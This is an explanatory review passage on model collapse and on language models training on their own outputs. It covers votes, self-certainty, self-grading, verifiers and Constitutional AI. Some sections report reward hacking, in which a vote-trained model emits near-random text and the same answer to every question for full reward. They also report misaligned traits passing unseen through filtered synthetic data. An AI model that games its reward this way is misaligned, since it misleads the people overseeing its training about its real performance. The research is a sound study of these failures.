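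Whether accumulation avoids collapse depends on how collapse is defined. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say it does, because the error stays bounded. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, define collapse as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of real data. In this example, the accumulating model has 163 times the error of such a model by generation 100, so it has collapsed under their definition. The first model also had a lower error than every later model, so ignoring the synthetic data would have been better.

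Language models gave similar results. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and then on stories the models had written. Test error rose when new stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when new stories were added to the old ones. When synthetic stories accumulated without the original set, the models still got worse, but more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data in this experiment were also synthetic.

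Accumulation did not protect every kind of model. The error of variational autoencoders, an older type of image generator, kept rising slowly on pictures of faces. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

### When keeping everything is not enough

*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) extended the positive result from regression to a broad class of models trained by maximum likelihood. These models stay close to the truth even as the share of real data in the accumulated set shrinks towards zero, if three main conditions hold: the probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, every version of the model gives nonzero probability to the same outcomes, and the data can distinguish one version from another. The amount of data per generation needs to grow only very slowly with the number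 of generations.

Without such conditions, models can collapse quickly. Barzilai and Shamir constructed families of models in which the first generation is excellent but the second has a fixed chance of being badly wrong, even with all the original data still in the training set. They built these families as counterexamples, and they expect neural networks to meet the conditions at least approximately. But the families show that keeping the original data is not always enough to prevent collapse.

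Classification can fail under more ordinary conditions. In *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026), Amin, Bie and colleagues consider a program that must find the cut-off between two classes. It accumulates examples, some with true labels and others labelled by its previous version, and always chooses the cut-off that disagrees with the fewest labels. They prove that its error can stop falling once more than half of the new labels come from the previous version. Wherever that version was wrong, most new labels repeat its mistake, so the cut-off that best fits them tends to repeat it too. Amin and colleagues also describe algorithms that avoid this problem at any level of contamination, but they don't consider how much computation those algorithms need.

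When models train on each other's output, real data may not protect a model that also learns from an unreliable source. Wu, Zhou and Su represent models as points in a network, with arrows showing which models' output each one trains on. A model that trains only on its own output collapses. Any model that learns from it collapses too, even if it also receives natural data every round. A model can train entirely on synthetic data and remain stable if every chain of sources behind it leads back to a reliable source.

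### How much fresh data keeps the loop stable

All these results suggest adding new human data as the loop runs. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) worked out how much a Gaussian model needs if it keeps all its data and cannot tell real samples from generated ones. For each round, they multiplied the real share of the new batch by the batch's share of all the data so far. The estimates converge on the truth exactly when the sum of these products over all rounds grows without limit.

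Any fixed share of fresh data, even 1%, meets this condition. The share can also shrink over time, if it does so slowly enough. With batches of equal size, batch t makes up roughly 1/t of the data so far, so a fresh share that falls like 1/log t meets the condition, but one that falls like 1/√t shrinks too fast.

But convergence can be very slow. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error in the mean falls like 1/t over t rounds, as it would with real data alone. If more than half is synthetic, it falls like 1/t^(2f), according to Amin and colleagues' formula, where f is the fresh share. Cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about ten times as many rounds if most of the data is fresh, 100 times as many if 25% is, and 100,000 times as many if 10% is. A small fresh share therefore prevents collapse in theory but may help little over any realistic number of rounds.

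A loop that discards old data can also reach a stable state, as long as each round includes some fresh samples. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), another paper by Khelifa and colleagues, shows that an error from m generations ago shrinks to (1 − f)^(2m) of its original size, where f is the share of fresh samples in each round. Ignoring constants, the accumulated error levels off at about 5.3 times a single round's error when f is 10%, 1.3 times at 50%, and 1.01 times at 90%. Experiments on simulated data fit this pattern, since after 20 generations the samples had scattered widely at 10%, spread moderately at 50% and hardly changed at 90%.

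This work does not establish a single percentage of human data that training needs. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) derives a minimum ratio of human to synthetic data for stability, but Turgeman and Tirer's model has no minimum because it keeps all its data. Shumailov and colleagues limited the damage over nine generations with 10% human data, taken from the original dataset rather than newly collected. In the theory of accumulating data, the most consistent threshold is half, where learning slows down or, in Amin and colleagues' classification example, can stall.

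### How collapse differs from drift

Keeping real data in the training set is similar to keeping weight on the seeds in bootstrapping, as the von Neumann kernel does. Amin and colleagues use a method close to both. When nearly all new data is synthetic, they estimate the mean better by giving the first round, which is all real data, full weight and weighting each later round by its share of fresh real data. If that share is 10%, each later round gets a weight of one tenth.

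Model collapse mainly loses rare content, as when a model stops producing an unusual word, while semantic drift adds wrong content, as when a list of tourist sites comes to include Britney Spears. Larger samples slow the loss of rare words, but they would not have helped Komachi's program, because its final ranking depends on how words and patterns are connected, not on chance.

The remedies differ for the same reason. Fresh human text can restore a word that a model no longer produces. It would not have stopped NELL from classing browser files as baked goods, because NELL's input was already web pages written by people. The errors were in NELL's labels, and correcting them requires a person or system that can supply the right answer.

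Some loops have both problems. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studied programs that use labels from an earlier model to pick a few useful variables out of thousands before fitting a model. As the labels change, the program can rank a relevant variable below an irrelevant one and discard the relevant one. In tests on a dataset with 4,088 gene measurements, repeated relabelling moved the program's selection away from the variables it chose with real labels. Accumulating data helps if the relevant variables still rank highest under the combined labels. If the ranking has already reversed, a larger sample only makes the program more likely to produce the wrong order.

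### Questions that a model sets itself

Content can be lost before any retraining, because the text a model writes may not cover everything in its source. In one common method, a model writes and answers questions about a document, and developers use the pairs to teach the same model or another one. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of a document such questions cover. The researchers used two versions of Qwen3, with 4 and 32 billion parameters, to generate between 4,000 and 65,000 question-answer pairs and other exercises for each of three document collections.

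The exercises eventually drew on 76% to 94% of the text. Most of this coverage came early, and after that the models kept using the same passages and left others unused. Using five kinds of prompt, from factual questions to creative tasks, increased the total coverage, but the different kinds often drew on the same passages.

Layout as well as content influenced what the questions were about. When the researchers put a banner reading "MOST IMPORTANT PASSAGE IN THIS EXCERPT" above an unremarkable paragraph, the share of questions about it rose from 25% to 36%. When they scattered a block of leftover web formatting code through the documents, more than three quarters of the exercises in some settings were about the code. Asking about one specified sentence at a time reduced this bias.

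The models also wrote some exercises that had no basis in the text. On the worst collection, the researchers could find no reliable support for about 13% of the smaller model's exercises and 12% of the larger model's. On another collection, the figures were 10% and 3%. Errors of this kind contribute to drift, while the skipped passages are closer to collapse. Alimaskina and colleagues measured only one round of generation, so their results show how a loop might begin but not how far it would go.

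### Filtering with a verifier

Developers can also use a verifier to remove bad examples before training. A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects generated data, such as a program, another model or a person. It doesn't need to be very accurate or able to produce good answers itself.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a weak verifier accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it keeps 40 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so 67% of the training data is right. If each new model is right as often as its training data, another round of filtering raises this to 80%, and two more rounds raise it to 94%.

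Experiments suggest that a weak verifier can be enough to prevent collapse. Feng and colleagues, in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), found that imperfect verifiers could do this for models that calculated the eigenvalues of matrices or summarised news. Amin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Escaping Collapse* (2025), drawing on boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. They recommend spending scarce labelling effort on the examples the model finds hardest. Barzilai and Shamir cite both papers as evidence that even a little feedback based on the truth can greatly reduce the risk of collapse.

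The calculation above assumes that the verifier catches every kind of mistake equally well. Suppose instead that 10 of the 50 wrong answers are of a kind it tends to miss. The table shows the share of right answers after repeated filtering and retraining.

| How often the verifier accepts the 10 | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 10 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, like other wrong answers | 50% | 67% | 80% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
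| 80%, like right answers | 50% | 63% | 71% | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 90%, more often than right answers | 50% | 62% | 69% | 73% | 61% | 32% |

When the verifier accepts the missed errors as often as right answers, accuracy levels off at 83%, because filtering leaves one such error for every five right answers. When it accepts those errors slightly more often, accuracy rises for four rounds and then falls as they gradually displace right answers. In that case, someone who stopped checking after the fourth round would conclude that the method worked.

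Yi and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025). Training on verified data improves the model at first, but in the long run it pulls the model towards the verifier's beliefs. Unless the verifier is perfect, the gains level off and can reverse. Filtering therefore replaces the model's errors with the verifier's, which helps only while the verifier is more accurate than the model.

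A filter can also learn from a small amount of labelled data. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to select samples that pull the model back towards an early, trusted estimate, and report that this prevents collapse without requiring ever-larger datasets. They tested the method on simulated data from simple distributions, where a good sample is much easier to define than in ordinary text.

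### How realistic is collapse?

*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) argues that the most alarming predictions rest on conditions that real developers do not create. It counts eight definitions of collapse in the literature and concludes that several of the best-known scenarios are easy to avoid. Schaeffer also co-wrote the study of accumulation, which uses the growth of training sets to make the same argument. Meta's Llama 1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, which suggests that developers were adding to their data rather than replacing it.

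This is a strong objection to the main 2024 experiment, in which all human text disappeared after one generation, but a weaker one to the possibility that synthetic text slows progress. Turgeman and Tirer note that generative models have continued to improve dramatically, but that doesn't show how much better they would be with the same amount of human text. Wu, Zhou and Su's definition depends on that comparison.

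Researchers also disagree about whether the damage is permanent. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes recovery from collapse as nearly impossible. That is true of a closed loop, where a lost word cannot return, but not of Turgeman and Tirer's model, in which any steady supply of fresh data eventually corrects the estimates.

Evidence about what developers do is mostly indirect. Two 2026 papers suggest that developers now use much synthetic data deliberately. Wu, Zhou and Su describe such data as central to developing language models, and Alimaskina and colleagues call question-answer generation a default way to teach them. Developers know where that data came from and can check it before use. Text from the web is harder to manage. Turgeman and Tirer point out that people still commonly train on uncurated data, and that the problem of reliably detecting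 generated text remains unsolved.

Filtering web text can also do harm. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses a text collection's vocabulary, its rare phrases and how much several small language models disagree about it to estimate how contaminated it is with synthetic text. A small fine-tuning test found no loss of accuracy from the contamination, but it did find signs of harm from removing more text than was synthetic. The test covered only one generation of synthetic text, so it can't show what happens after many, but it is a reason not to remove text simply because it looks machine-made.

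### Traits that pass through clean data

Filters usually check the content of training examples, but a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in a 2025 paper of that name. They gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate data with no apparent connection to owls, such as lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, which lacked the trait, on these lists. The copy also came to prefer owls.

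According to Xie and Hu's review, the effect persisted after the researchers filtered the data, and it also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning. It did not appear when the teacher and the student came from different original models. This suggests that the signal depends on how one particular network stores its knowledge, and that the numbers carry no message about owls that any reader could decode.

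A short calculation shows why a shared origin matters. Suppose the trait comes from a small change Δ to the original model's parameters. Let J be the table of how strongly each output depends on each parameter. The change then alters the outputs by about JΔ. A student that starts from the original parameters and learns to match those outputs moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether this brings it closer to the teacher, multiply the student's movement by the teacher's change:

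Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

This number is a square, so it cannot be negative. This means that for small steps, the student moves towards the teacher or stays the same distance from it, whatever the outputs are about. The argument doesn't apply to a student with different original parameters, because its J is different. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a single small training step.

Subliminal learning is distinct from model collapse because it takes only one round of training and doesn't necessarily make the student worse at anything. The trait can be harmless, but Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misaligned behaviour this way. Xie and Hu list whether traits survive several rounds as an open question. But a model that trains on its own output always shares an origin with its teacher, so self-training meets the main condition for the effect. A verifier that checks each answer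 for mistakes could approve every example and still let the trait through.

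## Models that reward themselves by vote, confidence or score

Reinforcement learning gives each example a number, called a reward, rather than just keeping or dropping it as a filter does, and trains the model to produce more of what scores well. In each step, a language model usually writes several answers to a question, a rule scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more probable and those with below-average scores less probable. If every answer gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that question.

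When models train on mathematics problems, the reward is usually 1 for an answer that matches a known solution and 0 otherwise, so someone has to supply the solutions. Self-reward removes that requirement by computing the reward from the model's own votes, confidence or judgements.

### Voting between two answers

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used votes. The title stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the questions it will later be tested on, without seeing their answers. Each step has four parts:

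1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
3. Each answer that matches the label earns 1, and every other answer earns 0.
4. Training on 32 of the answers makes the rewarded ones more probable, and the next vote uses the updated model.

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. With 15 samples, the right answer wins if it appears at least eight times. The chance of that is the sum, for k from 8 to 15, of

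C(15, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ,

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of 15.

| Chance that one sample is right | Chance that 15 samples elect the right answer | With 63 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 79% | 95% |

Voting therefore reinforces whichever answer the model already favours. Taking more samples identifies that answer more reliably, which helps only if the answer is correct.

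If a share f of the samples gave the winning answer, one training step raises that answer's raw score, relative to the other answer's, in proportion to f(1 − f). A vote of nine to six gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A unanimous vote gives zero, so training stops once the model always gives the same answer.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that repeatedly training a model on its own votes multiplies the odds of the winning answer by a fixed factor each round, if each round runs to its optimum. With a factor of 2, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 75%, 86% and 92% in three rounds and then approaches 100%, whether or not it is correct. The proof assumes that the same answer keeps winning, and real training moves only part of the way to the optimum in each round.

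### When wrong answers scatter

Most mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so the right answer can win with far less than half the votes if the other votes are spread out.

Zuo and colleagues describe a second benefit, the "lucky hit", in which a wrong label still produces a correct reward. A wrong answer should get a reward of 0, and it does whenever it differs from the label, even if the label is also wrong. When the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, only 37% of its vote labels were right, but 92% of its rewards were. The label was the model's most common answer, which made up only 16.6% of its samples on average, so most wrong answers differed from it. Lucky hits cannot happen on a question with two possible answers, because a wrong label makes every reward wrong.

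But the 92% makes the training signal look better than it is. If none of the samples is right, a reward based on the true solution would give them all 0, and the model would learn nothing. The vote instead rewards the most common wrong answer, so the model learns to give it more often, even though most of the individual rewards are still correct.

The gains were still large. The model's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, an easier set. On a third set, a smaller model finished more than 20 points above its initial accuracy with voting, so it did more than memorise its first votes. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, the changes for six models ranged from −1.4 to +4.9 points. The gains may have been smaller there because wrong answers have less room to scatter in multiple choice, or because the models knew less science.

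Part of the improvement probably came from learning to finish an answer properly. Before training, the smaller model scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 36.3% on problems two levels harder, so weak mathematics alone is unlikely to explain its low score on the easiest problems. Training raised that score to 71.2% and cut the average response from 2,339 tokens to 624.

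### Rewarding certainty

Voting needs final answers that a program can compare. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, avoided this by rewarding the model's certainty as it writes. For each token, they computed

−(1/V) Σ log(V pⱼ),

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, pⱼ is the probability of token j, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. They averaged the result over the response and called it self-certainty. It is zero when all tokens are equally likely. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 60% and 40% score 0.02, 90% and 10% score 0.51, and 99% and 1% score 1.61. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right.

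For each problem, the model wrote seven responses, and training favoured those with above-average self-certainty. The table shows the percentage of tasks that a 3-billion-parameter model solved after training with different rewards on mathematics problems. The last two columns show results on programming tests.

| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
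| Match with the known solution | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Match with the vote | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Self-certainty came close to the other rewards on mathematics and did better on code. Zhao and colleagues think this is because it rewards the whole response and not only its last line.

With longer training, a model's self-certainty can rise without its answers becoming more accurate. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which average self-certainty rose from 93.74 at the model's best checkpoint to 101.60 at its last, where the model checked its work repeatedly but still answered wrongly.

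Other measures of certainty fail in ways that follow from their formulas. He et al. found that rewarding the probability of a whole response made responses too short. Ten tokens at 90% each have a joint probability of 35%, while twenty have 12%, so a model can raise its reward by writing less. Rewarding low average entropy made responses too long, because repeated text is easy to predict, so padding a response with it lowers the average.

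### The model as its own judge

Neither votes nor token probabilities suit a request such as "explain this contract", where many different answers are good. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model grade its responses instead. They started from Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of answering and 1,630 examples of grading. Then they repeated this procedure:

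1. A separate, fixed model writes new requests.
2. The model being trained writes four responses to each request.
3. The same model grades every response from 0 to 5, three times, and the program averages the grades.
4. Training teaches the model to prefer the response with the highest grade to the one with the lowest.

GPT-4 compared the self-rewarding model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo and judged them better in 9.9% of comparisons before the first round of self-reward, 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second. The model also became slightly better at judging responses. It agreed with human rankings for 78.7% of pairs at the start and 81.7% at the end, although it had received no further examples of grading.

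The average response more than doubled in length over the same period, and Yuan and colleagues note that longer responses are known to tend to get higher grades. Three of the researchers also preferred the later versions without knowing which model had written each response, but they compared responses to only 50 requests. Performance in mathematics improved little on one benchmark and got slightly worse on another. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that methods of this kind do poorly in mathematics generally.

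Self-grading also depends heavily on the grading instructions. Before any training on how to grade, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when told to award points for separate qualities, and on 26.6% when told to choose one of five descriptions. Yuan and colleagues ran only two rounds of self-reward, with one model, and left open whether longer training would lead the model to exploit its own grading.

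### Self-improvement as sharpening

None of these rewards brings in outside information, so it is odd that they work at all. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain this as "sharpening", meaning any process that shifts a model towards responses it already scores highly. They accept that self-training cannot create information the model lacks. But it can make existing information easier to reach, because finding a model's best response may take a very long search, while scoring a given response is quick.

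In the simplest case, the reward is the logarithm of the probability p(y) that the original model gives to response y. A penalty of strength β keeps the new model near the original. The new model's best probabilities are then proportional to

p(y) × exp(log p(y) / β) = p(y)^(1 + 1/β).

With β = 1, training squares each response's probability and rescales the results. If two responses start with probabilities of 60% and 40%, they end up at 69% and 31%. This is like halving the temperature, but applied to whole responses rather than single tokens.

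Whether this helps a model that draws its responses at random depends on whether its most probable response is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and 70 different wrong answers 1% of the time each. Complete sharpening would raise its accuracy from 30% to 100%. If one wrong answer instead had a probability of 40%, complete sharpening would reduce its accuracy to zero.

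The original model must also produce good responses often enough for them to appear among its samples, a condition that Huang and colleagues call coverage. If a good response has a probability of one in a thousand, 50 samples will miss it 95% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on the best samples depends on coverage, while reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can sometimes work without it.

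To look for sharpening on individual problems, He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a certainty reward. On 22 of them, the model became more confident in its first answer, whether or not it was right. On the other three, the answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

Training on one problem can still correct a model's answer to another. In a second test, He and colleagues chose six problems on which the reward mostly favoured wrong answers. Training on any one of them corrected the model's answers to two problems it had not trained on. Effects like this could explain how Zuo and colleagues' model became more accurate than its own early votes, since sharpening each question separately could not have produced that gain.

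### When the reward rises and accuracy falls

Huang and colleagues' theory uses a fixed copy of the original model to compute rewards. In most voting and certainty methods, the rewards come from the model being trained, so they change with it.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran such a loop on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it with vote rewards on 17,398 competition problems, using 16 problems per step and 32 samples per problem. At first, accuracy on other competitions rose as fast as it did when training on known solutions. It roughly doubled, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed, while training on known solutions kept improving the model. At the peak, the model had seen less than two thirds of the problems.

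The vote reward jumped around the time of the collapse. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to every question, which earns a perfect reward because all the samples agree. This is called reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing the intended task.

A model trained by vote may still have the knowledge to solve a problem even when its final answer is wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a model with 3 billion parameters. After 846 steps of vote training on science questions, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and both responses earned full reward.

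He and colleagues repeated vote training with several models, and *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a milder case in which accuracy stalled. The first four rows use the same collection of problems.

| Study | Model | Training questions | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | About 17,000 problems | Accuracy peaked at 400–600 steps |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most stable settings | About 17,000 problems | Collapse at about 1,000 steps |
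| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | About 17,000 problems | Nearly all rewards wrong by step 200 |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | About 17,000 problems | Failure by step 40 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32 or 128 problems | None within 600 steps |
| *From the Inside Out* | Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | Accuracy levelled off at about step 125 |

The step counts are not strictly comparable, since 1,000 steps was about four passes through the problems for He and colleagues and less than one for Shafayat and colleagues. He and colleagues varied the temperature, the number of samples and other settings across five kinds of self-reward. Models eventually got worse under nearly every combination, and the settings mostly affected how soon. The choice of starting model mattered more than the settings. For a relative of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had first been trained on worked reasoning, more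 than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout. Models that took longer to collapse when rewarded by vote also gained more from training on known solutions, so a short training run that continues until the model collapses can help developers choose a model.

Small sets of problems are safer, which *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains by what the problems have in common. A change that affects one problem gains reward only from that problem, while a general preference for answering 0 gains a little from all of them. The pull towards a shared shortcut therefore grows with the number of problems. With 32 problems, the model can instead settle on an answer to each, after which the votes are unanimous and training stops. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) similarly examines whether the errors in a batch of vote rewards have a shared component, as a way to tell when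 votes can replace known solutions.

A model can avoid collapse even when its labels are wrong. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps of training, every vote label was wrong, yet the model's accuracy on two other sets of problems had improved. The model cannot have improved by learning the right answers to those 32 problems, so the gain must have come from something more general, such as clearer formatting or better use of what the model already knew.

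Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. Stopping training at peak accuracy worked, and known solutions to 1% of the problems were enough to find the peak. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, even when they used agreement among the votes to identify the easiest problems. Taking all the votes from the original model before training began kept training stable and reached about the same accuracy as updating the votes. Some of these fixed labels were wrong, but training could no longer make the wrong labels more common.

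Other methods try to correct the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to answers that pass a check with an outside tool. It also finds that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists other safeguards, such as ignoring uncertain votes or intervening when right answers start to disappear from the samples. It concludes that these safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

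### On-Policy Self-Training

The most complete recent success needs neither solutions nor problems. Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, gave small Gemma 4 models from Google nothing but topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra". The method uses two versions of the model, a student and a teacher:

1. The teacher, or a frozen copy of the original model, writes a question, a line of reasoning and a proposed answer.
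2. The program keeps the question only if the same model reaches that answer again from the question alone, and again after rewording it.
3. It drops the question if the student already gives that answer every time.
4. The student answers the remaining questions without help.
5. The teacher, which also sees the reasoning and the proposed answer, computes its own probabilities for each next token of the student's response. Training moves the student's probabilities towards them.

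The teacher is a running average of recent versions of the student, so the proposed answer is only a hint, which the teacher can partly discount if its other knowledge supports a different answer.

When the smaller model answered without first writing out its reasoning, self-training raised its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 37.5% to 47.7%. Fine-tuning directly on the same generated answers gave 38.3%, and rewarding agreement with them gave 37.3%. When the model could reason first, it already scored 69.9%, and self-training added only 1.2 points. This suggests that much of the gain without reasoning came from helping the model use knowledge it could previously reach only by reasoning. That cannot explain all of the improvement, because scores on grade-school mathematics rose by 8.2 points even with reasoning.

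Sick and colleagues also turned off both filters and replaced three quarters of the proposed answers with wrong ones. The model still reached 40.8%, while direct fine-tuning fell to 33.1%, below its starting score. But with the filters on and no hint, the model reached 40.6%, so much of the gain that remained despite the wrong answers probably did not depend on the hints.

The errors in that test were also inserted from outside. An error that the model makes consistently is more dangerous, because it will pass the check for a repeated answer and the teacher will rate it as plausible. Sick and colleagues say that their check measures consistency, not correctness, and that consistent errors still enter training.

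MMLU accuracy peaked after seven rounds but did not collapse, and was 46.2% after both 12 and 20 rounds. The averaging was essential, since a teacher that copied the latest student reached only 38.1%. Like Shafayat and colleagues' fixed votes, a teacher that changes slowly limits how quickly a new mistake can affect the next round of training. Other abilities could still decline, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 56.5% to 51.6% when the model trained on three subjects at once. Choosing the best round still requires labelled questions, and Sick and colleagues list deciding when to stop without them as future work.

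### Must selection come from the environment?

In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) argue that self-training needs a judge outside the model, because a model's statements can be consistent without being true. They think adding a second model does not solve this, because the two can drift into rewarding each other. They argue that the rule for choosing which data to keep must lie outside the model, depend on the consequences of what the model does, and be hard to manipulate.

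The researchers built a system to this design, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote and ran code in a simulated computer network to free storage space. The system kept the records of attempts that freed space and discarded the rest. After each batch of about 4,500 records, they fine-tuned the original model again, adding 500 older examples to preserve its other skills.

One line of models trained on all past data. In separate tests, the average space gained per attempt rose from 5.2 to 18.1 gigabytes after the first round of training. The next ten versions mostly stayed between 20 and 22 gigabytes, with one at 26, and the last reached 25.6. This large early gain followed by slow, uneven progress looks much like the curves from self-reward, but it did not end in collapse.

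Votes, self-certainty and On-Policy Self-Training all raised accuracy on questions with known solutions without an environment choosing the training examples, so the claim that a model cannot usefully select its own data is wrong if taken literally. The evidence better fits the weaker claim that improvement cannot continue for long without outside selection. Self-reward on large problem sets peaked and collapsed, and the stable versions levelled off. But Dodgson and colleagues' system also slowed down, and all three model lines they compare used environmental selection, so the comparison does not show how self-reward would have performed on the same task.

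They also say that their design makes it impossible to optimise a stand-in for success. That is true only if free storage space is itself the goal. Free space is a poor measure of success for anyone who wants a working computer, and some of the simulated networks ended up too broken to use.

### Rewards from program tests and proof checkers

For narrower tasks, tests and proof checkers meet Dodgson and colleagues' conditions. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. Neither result depends on how confident the model is or how many of its samples agree.

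On the two-answer question, a model that is right 40% of the time gets a correct vote label only 21% of the time, so voting usually rewards the wrong answer. A checker rewards the right answer whenever it appears, so training moves the model towards it even from 40%. But the model must sometimes produce a right answer. If each sample has a 1% chance of being right, 32 samples will include at least one right answer 28% of the time. When none is right, every reward is 0 and training doesn't change the model.

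A model can invent its own problems and still have a program check the answers. Absolute Zero, for example, writes programming tasks and runs code to establish the correct results, so it needs no human-written problems or solutions. This guarantees only that an answer passes the check. A faulty program can pass a weak set of tests, and if a problem is badly translated into formal language, a valid proof will prove a different statement from the one intended.

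When a task is easy to check, a model's own verdict may be good enough to use as a reward. He and colleagues tried this with a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, where checking a solution takes only arithmetic. The model was rewarded according to whether it judged its own solution right or wrong. At around step 200, the share of correct rewards fell as the model found wrong solutions that it judged to be right. The share then recovered, and the model kept improving until it solved many more puzzles than it did with a certainty reward. The result depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. A version with instruction training succeeded with both wordings of the checking prompt that were tried, rising from just over 60% of puzzles solved to more than 80%, while a version without it succeeded with only one.

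## Models that criticise their own answers

In self-critique, a model assesses its own answer in writing and uses the assessment to revise it. This is meant to improve the answer, whereas a vote or a grade can only pick the best one in a batch. The two main ways to train on the results are to fine-tune a model on the revised answers, or to have a model judge which of two versions is better and train on that preference. Both let the model's judgements of its own work shape its parameters, so if the process repeats, the changed model writes the next critiques.

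### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train an assistant at Anthropic to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label which answers were harmful. People still labelled helpfulness. For harm, the human guidance consisted of 16 written principles and a few worked examples. The first stage produced revised answers:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a request designed to draw out harmful content.
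2. The model criticises its answer according to a randomly chosen principle.
3. It rewrites the answer in light of the critique.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with new principles, for four revisions in all.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

In one example, a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. In its critique, the model wrote that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and it revised its answer to advise against the idea.

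In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 requests, about three quarters of which were machine-written, and a feedback model chose the better answer according to a randomly chosen principle. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm.

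The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. With large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well. This suggests that more of the benefit came from rewriting the answer under a principle than from finding the specific fault.

The feedback model was also overconfident when it reasoned in writing before choosing. In its reasoning, it usually stated which answer was better, so its probabilities came out close to 0% or 100%. Training on these probabilities produced more extreme responses, much as hard labels made image classifiers overconfident. The researchers got better results by keeping every probability between 40% and 60%. Too much training also made some answers harsh, or filled them with stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

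### Kimi K2's critic

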